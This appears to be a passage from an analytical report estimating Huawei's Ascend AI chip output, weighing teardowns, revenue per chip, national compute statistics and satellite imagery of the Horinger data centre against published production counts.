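TSMC responded that the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die". If so, the samples don't support the rumour that Huawei was still receiving new Ascend dies from TSMC. The circuit layout alone can't show when a die was made, because a die from a later wafer could have the same design. A date on the package would show only when the chip was assembled, because the TSMC silicon was shipped to China and then cut and packaged, according to industry sources cited in TrendForce's *Huawei’s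 Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024).

Two samples also reveal very little about SMIC's share of the dies. If SMIC made the dies for a share *s* of all 910Cs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips all contain TSMC dies is:

(1 − *s*)ⁿ

If SMIC supplied the dies for half of the 910Cs, two random samples would both contain TSMC dies a quarter of the time. Even if SMIC's share were 78%, this would happen one time in twenty. The SMIC share at which all samples would contain TSMC dies one time in twenty falls to 26% with ten samples and about 10% with thirty.

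The samples were also not random. TechInsights had its first 910C by August 2025, a few months after mass shipments began, when Huawei was most likely to be using its TSMC stock. The teardown is therefore equally compatible with McGuire's suggestion that TSMC made all the 910C dies and with the account by Patel and colleagues, in which SMIC made some of them.

### What is known about the inside of a 950

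No physical teardown of an Ascend 950 appears to be public. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports the closest substitute, software tests on a working 950PR. The tests made each core follow a chain of memory addresses, in which every read gives the location of the next, and recorded the delays. The cores fell into two groups with different timing patterns, as expected for a chip with two processor dies.

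Shan and Patel also found many versions of the 950, with different core counts, cache sizes and memory stack heights. They think a few exist only for testing or in simulation. They think the rest exist because only some dies and memory stacks meet Huawei's target, so Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker dies.

This affects the die yield estimates. In the earlier worked example, 35% of Ascend 950 dies had no defects, and the same formula implies that another 37% have exactly one. If Huawei can sell half of the dies with one defect, the usable yield rises above 50%, and each wafer supplies about 50% more chips. CSIS said customers had little interest in partly disabled 910B dies, but Huawei's customers in 2026 have fewer alternatives.

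The tests don't show who made the dies or the memory. The chip's management software labels its 128 GB of memory as HBM, but Huawei calls this memory a form of HBM, so the label doesn't show how it was built. SemiAnalysis also obtained an early 950DT and recorded what each of its computing units did while running a DeepSeek model, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*. That work also examined software behaviour rather than the silicon.

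The physical evidence on SMIC's N+3 process comes from a phone processor, the Kirin 9030, described in TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) and a SemiAnalysis teardown. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded from the same chip that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips because yields on such large dies would be too low. If the 950PR uses N+3, as Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware believe, Huawei is selling a product that TechInsights thought impractical. Huawei could do this even with a very poor yield, because its customers can't easily buy elsewhere and the government wants domestic chips.

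### Revenue per chip

Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, and the company expected about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Dividing those figures by Epoch AI's production estimates of 800,000 and 1.5 million units gives about $9,400 and $8,000 per chip.

At the exchange rate implied by Reuters' September report, a 910C cost about $13,400 at the start of 2026 and a 950PR about $8,900. By September, a 910C cost at least $16,400 and a 950PR at least $11,900. Those prices allow a rough test of the published counts for 2025.

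| Source | Count for 2025 | Revenue per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 200,000 | $37,500 |
| McGuire, median scenario | 400,000 | $18,750 |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | $10,700 |
| IDC | 812,000 | $9,200 |
| Nvidia | 1 million | $7,500 |

If Huawei had sold only 200,000 chips, each would have brought in nearly three times the price of a 910C. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 therefore can't be the total number of Ascend chips, although it could be the number with Chinese dies. A total of 400,000 also looks too low, because even if every chip had been a 910C, the average price would have to be 40% above the early 2026 price. Revenue isn't enough to tell whether Huawei sold 700,000 chips or a million, because the average price depends too much on how many were 910Bs.

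That dependence makes revenue a better test of the product mix. Suppose a 910B sells for half as much as a 910C, in line with its computing power. If 300,000 of IDC's 812,000 units were 910Cs, as Bloomberg's sources indicated, and the rest were 910Bs, revenue would be $7.46 billion, almost exactly the reported figure. With Patel and colleagues' estimate of 653,000 910Cs, it would be $9.8 billion. This favours the smaller number of 910Cs only weakly, because Patel and colleagues' mix would fit just as well if Huawei's largest customers paid about a quarter less than the quoted price.

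The mismatch is larger in 2026. The table multiplies Epoch AI's product mix by the early 2026 prices of the 950PR and 910C, and by Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 for a 950DT.

| Chip | Units | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | $8,900 | $6.7 billion |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | $13,400 | $5.8 billion |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | $20,000 | $6.4 billion |
| Total | 1.5 million | $12,600 on average | $18.9 billion |

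The total is more than 50% above Huawei's forecast. At September's prices, including the $37,255 that Reuters reported for a 950DT, it would be about $28 billion.

Fewer units could explain the difference only if shipments fell by a third in the second half of the year, just as the 950PR was reaching full-scale production. At the average price in the table, $12 billion would buy about 950,000 chips, and IDC counted 572,000 shipments in the first half.

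Lower prices could explain it too, if customers paid 36% less than the table assumes. Tax could account for part of that gap, since Huawei's revenue is about 12% below the quoted prices if they include China's 13% value-added tax. Large discounts are harder to believe, because Huawei had more orders than it could fill. In July it was preparing to sell Ascend 950 systems in South Korea (Uko, 2026, *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*), but by September it had put off its global rollout because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

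Chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud business may not count as sales. Bloomberg's sources put these at about 100,000 910C chips in 2025, and leaving them out raises that year's average from $9,400 to $10,700. They would explain the whole gap in 2026 only if Huawei kept more than a third of its output by value, which seems like a lot when its customers are short of chips.

The most likely explanation is that the forecast leaves out most of the 950DTs. Huawei based the forecast on orders it had already received from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, months before the 950DT's planned release. Without the 950DT, the table's total is $12.5 billion, within about 4% of the forecast. The $12 billion forecast would then be compatible with Epoch AI's numbers for the 950PR and 910C, but we couldn't use it to check the number for the 950DT.

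The mismatch would be worse if Huawei's revenue figure includes whole servers. Part of the revenue would then come from networking equipment, ordinary processors and cabinets, and the revenue per Ascend would be less than $8,000.

### China's total computing power

ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is the sum of the five groups of chips in the table. Its 90% range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

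| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 |
| Huawei's chips | 701,000 |
| Other Chinese companies' chips | 203,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 |

Huawei accounts for a quarter of the total. If its chips had half the computing power in the table, the total would fall to 2.5 million, and if they had twice as much, it would rise to 3.5 million. Both are well within ChinaTalk's range. ChinaTalk took its 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs from Epoch AI, so the supply estimate isn't an independent count of Ascends.

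ChinaTalk's companion estimate starts from demand for computing and uses no production data, but it can't show whose chips did the work. It also depends on an assumption about how much of the chips' capacity goes to useful calculation. At 20% instead of 40%, the same work takes twice as many chips. The demand estimate nearly matched the supply estimate, but that can't show whether Huawei made 400,000 or 800,000 chips in a year.

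Chinese government statistics narrow the uncertainty a little, because they cover equipment installed in China and so should leave out the chips abroad. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 EFLOPS of AI computing power in June 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers. One EFLOPS is a million TFLOPS, so this equals about 800,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put the total at 1,590 EFLOPS by the end of the year. If that figure also uses 16-bit numbers, it equals 1.6 million H100s, not far below the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's sources inside China add up to.

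Subtracting legal imports and the chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors from the official total leaves about 945,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei. If the total also includes smuggled chips, only about 490,000 remain. ChinaTalk's figure of 701,000 is near the middle of that range. This is probably the best check of Huawei's cumulative output based on installed equipment, but it allows an error of about a third in either direction.

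It also depends on a suspicious increase in the official total, which doubled in six months. IDC, by contrast, had projected 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. Changing from 16-bit to 8-bit ratings would double the rated performance of many chips, even if no new ones were installed.

### The Horinger data centre

Satellite images provide a more direct look at installed Ascends. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They identified the cooling units on and around each building, estimated how much heat those units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the servers inside could draw. They left out one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips.

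Four buildings had enough cooling for a combined 286 MW of computing equipment. Three showed signs of use. Water vapour appeared above cooling towers at one, and some images showed coloured ghosting around the fans, which happens when the blades move between the satellite's recordings of different colours. The fourth was complete but probably wouldn't open until December 2026.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the three working buildings at 170 MW, after allowing for a report that only about 76% of the area's racks were occupied. Cottier and Bye estimate that these buildings contain about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. That is about 1,500 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the power for the rest of the server. If the true figure were 1,200 watts, the same power would run 25% more chips.

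The estimate of total power is independent of production estimates, but the estimate of which chips use it is not. Satellite images can't show which processors are in a rack, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start work four months after Huawei sells them. Their total of 81,000 H100-equivalents has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, which is about the same as the ratio between the highest and lowest well-known estimates of Huawei's output in 2025.

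The 105,000 910C chips at Horinger are about 11% of the 907,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one being Huawei's campus in Wuhu. If Wuhu has as many 910Cs, the two campuses hold less than a quarter of those sold.

The other chips may still be installed elsewhere. Huawei's count of more than 1,000 large 910C systems implies about 384,000 chips if each system is full, or 42% of Epoch AI's total, though some of those systems are presumably at Horinger and Wuhu. Huawei also sells 910Cs in smaller servers, which customers can put in ordinary data centres without an unusual number of cooling towers. Other large clusters are known only from their owners' claims. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, but "domestic" could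 mean chips from several companies. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim.

At any given time, many chips have also been sold but aren't yet running. Huawei shipped about 95,000 accelerators a month in the first half of 2026, so a four-month delay before they start running would put about 380,000 in this group. Delays can be much longer when the building isn't ready. One of Horinger's buildings was structurally complete in February 2025, except for several cooling towers, but Epoch AI first found it operating in an image from May 2026.

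A survey of data centres can give a fairly low minimum for the number of Ascend chips. It would be a real test of production estimates only if analysts could cover most of the large sites and learn from tenders or company documents which chips each site uses.

### Evidence that would separate the estimates

More teardowns, especially of the 950DT, would help most. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 implies that three-quarters of these chips contain Chinese memory. If that is right, the chance that five random 950DTs would all contain Korean memory is about one in a thousand. Tearing down a few chips from different customers could therefore show whether Chinese HBM production is much smaller than Epoch AI thinks. Date codes on the memory would show whether any Chinese factory was making HBM before July 2026, as Epoch AI's figure requires.

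Teardowns of a few dozen 910Cs with a range of assembly dates would help show how much SMIC contributed. If most chips from mid-2026 still had TSMC dies, SMIC had probably contributed little. If SMIC dies were already common in early 2025, SMIC had higher yields or allocated more capacity to Ascend than the pessimists believe, and more TSMC dies may remain in stock.

If foundry marks showed that even one 950 die came from one of Huawei's own factories, that would prove that SMIC's capacity no longer limits Huawei's supply. The same teardown could also measure the die's area and identify its process, which would replace two of the assumptions behind the yield estimates.

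Serial numbers could give a direct estimate of output if Huawei numbers its chips in order. If the highest serial number among *k* randomly chosen chips is *m*, the standard estimate of the total is *m* + *m* ÷ *k* − 1. For example, if the highest number among twenty 950PRs were 714,000, the estimate would be about 750,000, which is Huawei's reported target. Manufacturers can defeat this method by skipping or scrambling numbers.

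The data centre where DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 950DTs offers another test. Those chips need about 800,000 memory stacks, counting packaging losses. CXMT was only preparing for limited HBM3E production in late 2026, and memory it began making in December would be in finished chips in about May 2027. If satellite images show the whole site running before then, Huawei must have had far more smuggled memory than Epoch AI assumes, or a Chinese source that nobody has identified.

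IDC's full-year 2026 count should show whether Huawei shipped closer to 1.2 million or 1.5 million units, but a breakdown by model would be more informative. The 950PR probably doesn't use HBM, so if Huawei shipped far fewer than 750,000 of them, the most likely reason would be a shortage of processor dies. That would make the lower estimates of SMIC's output much more credible.
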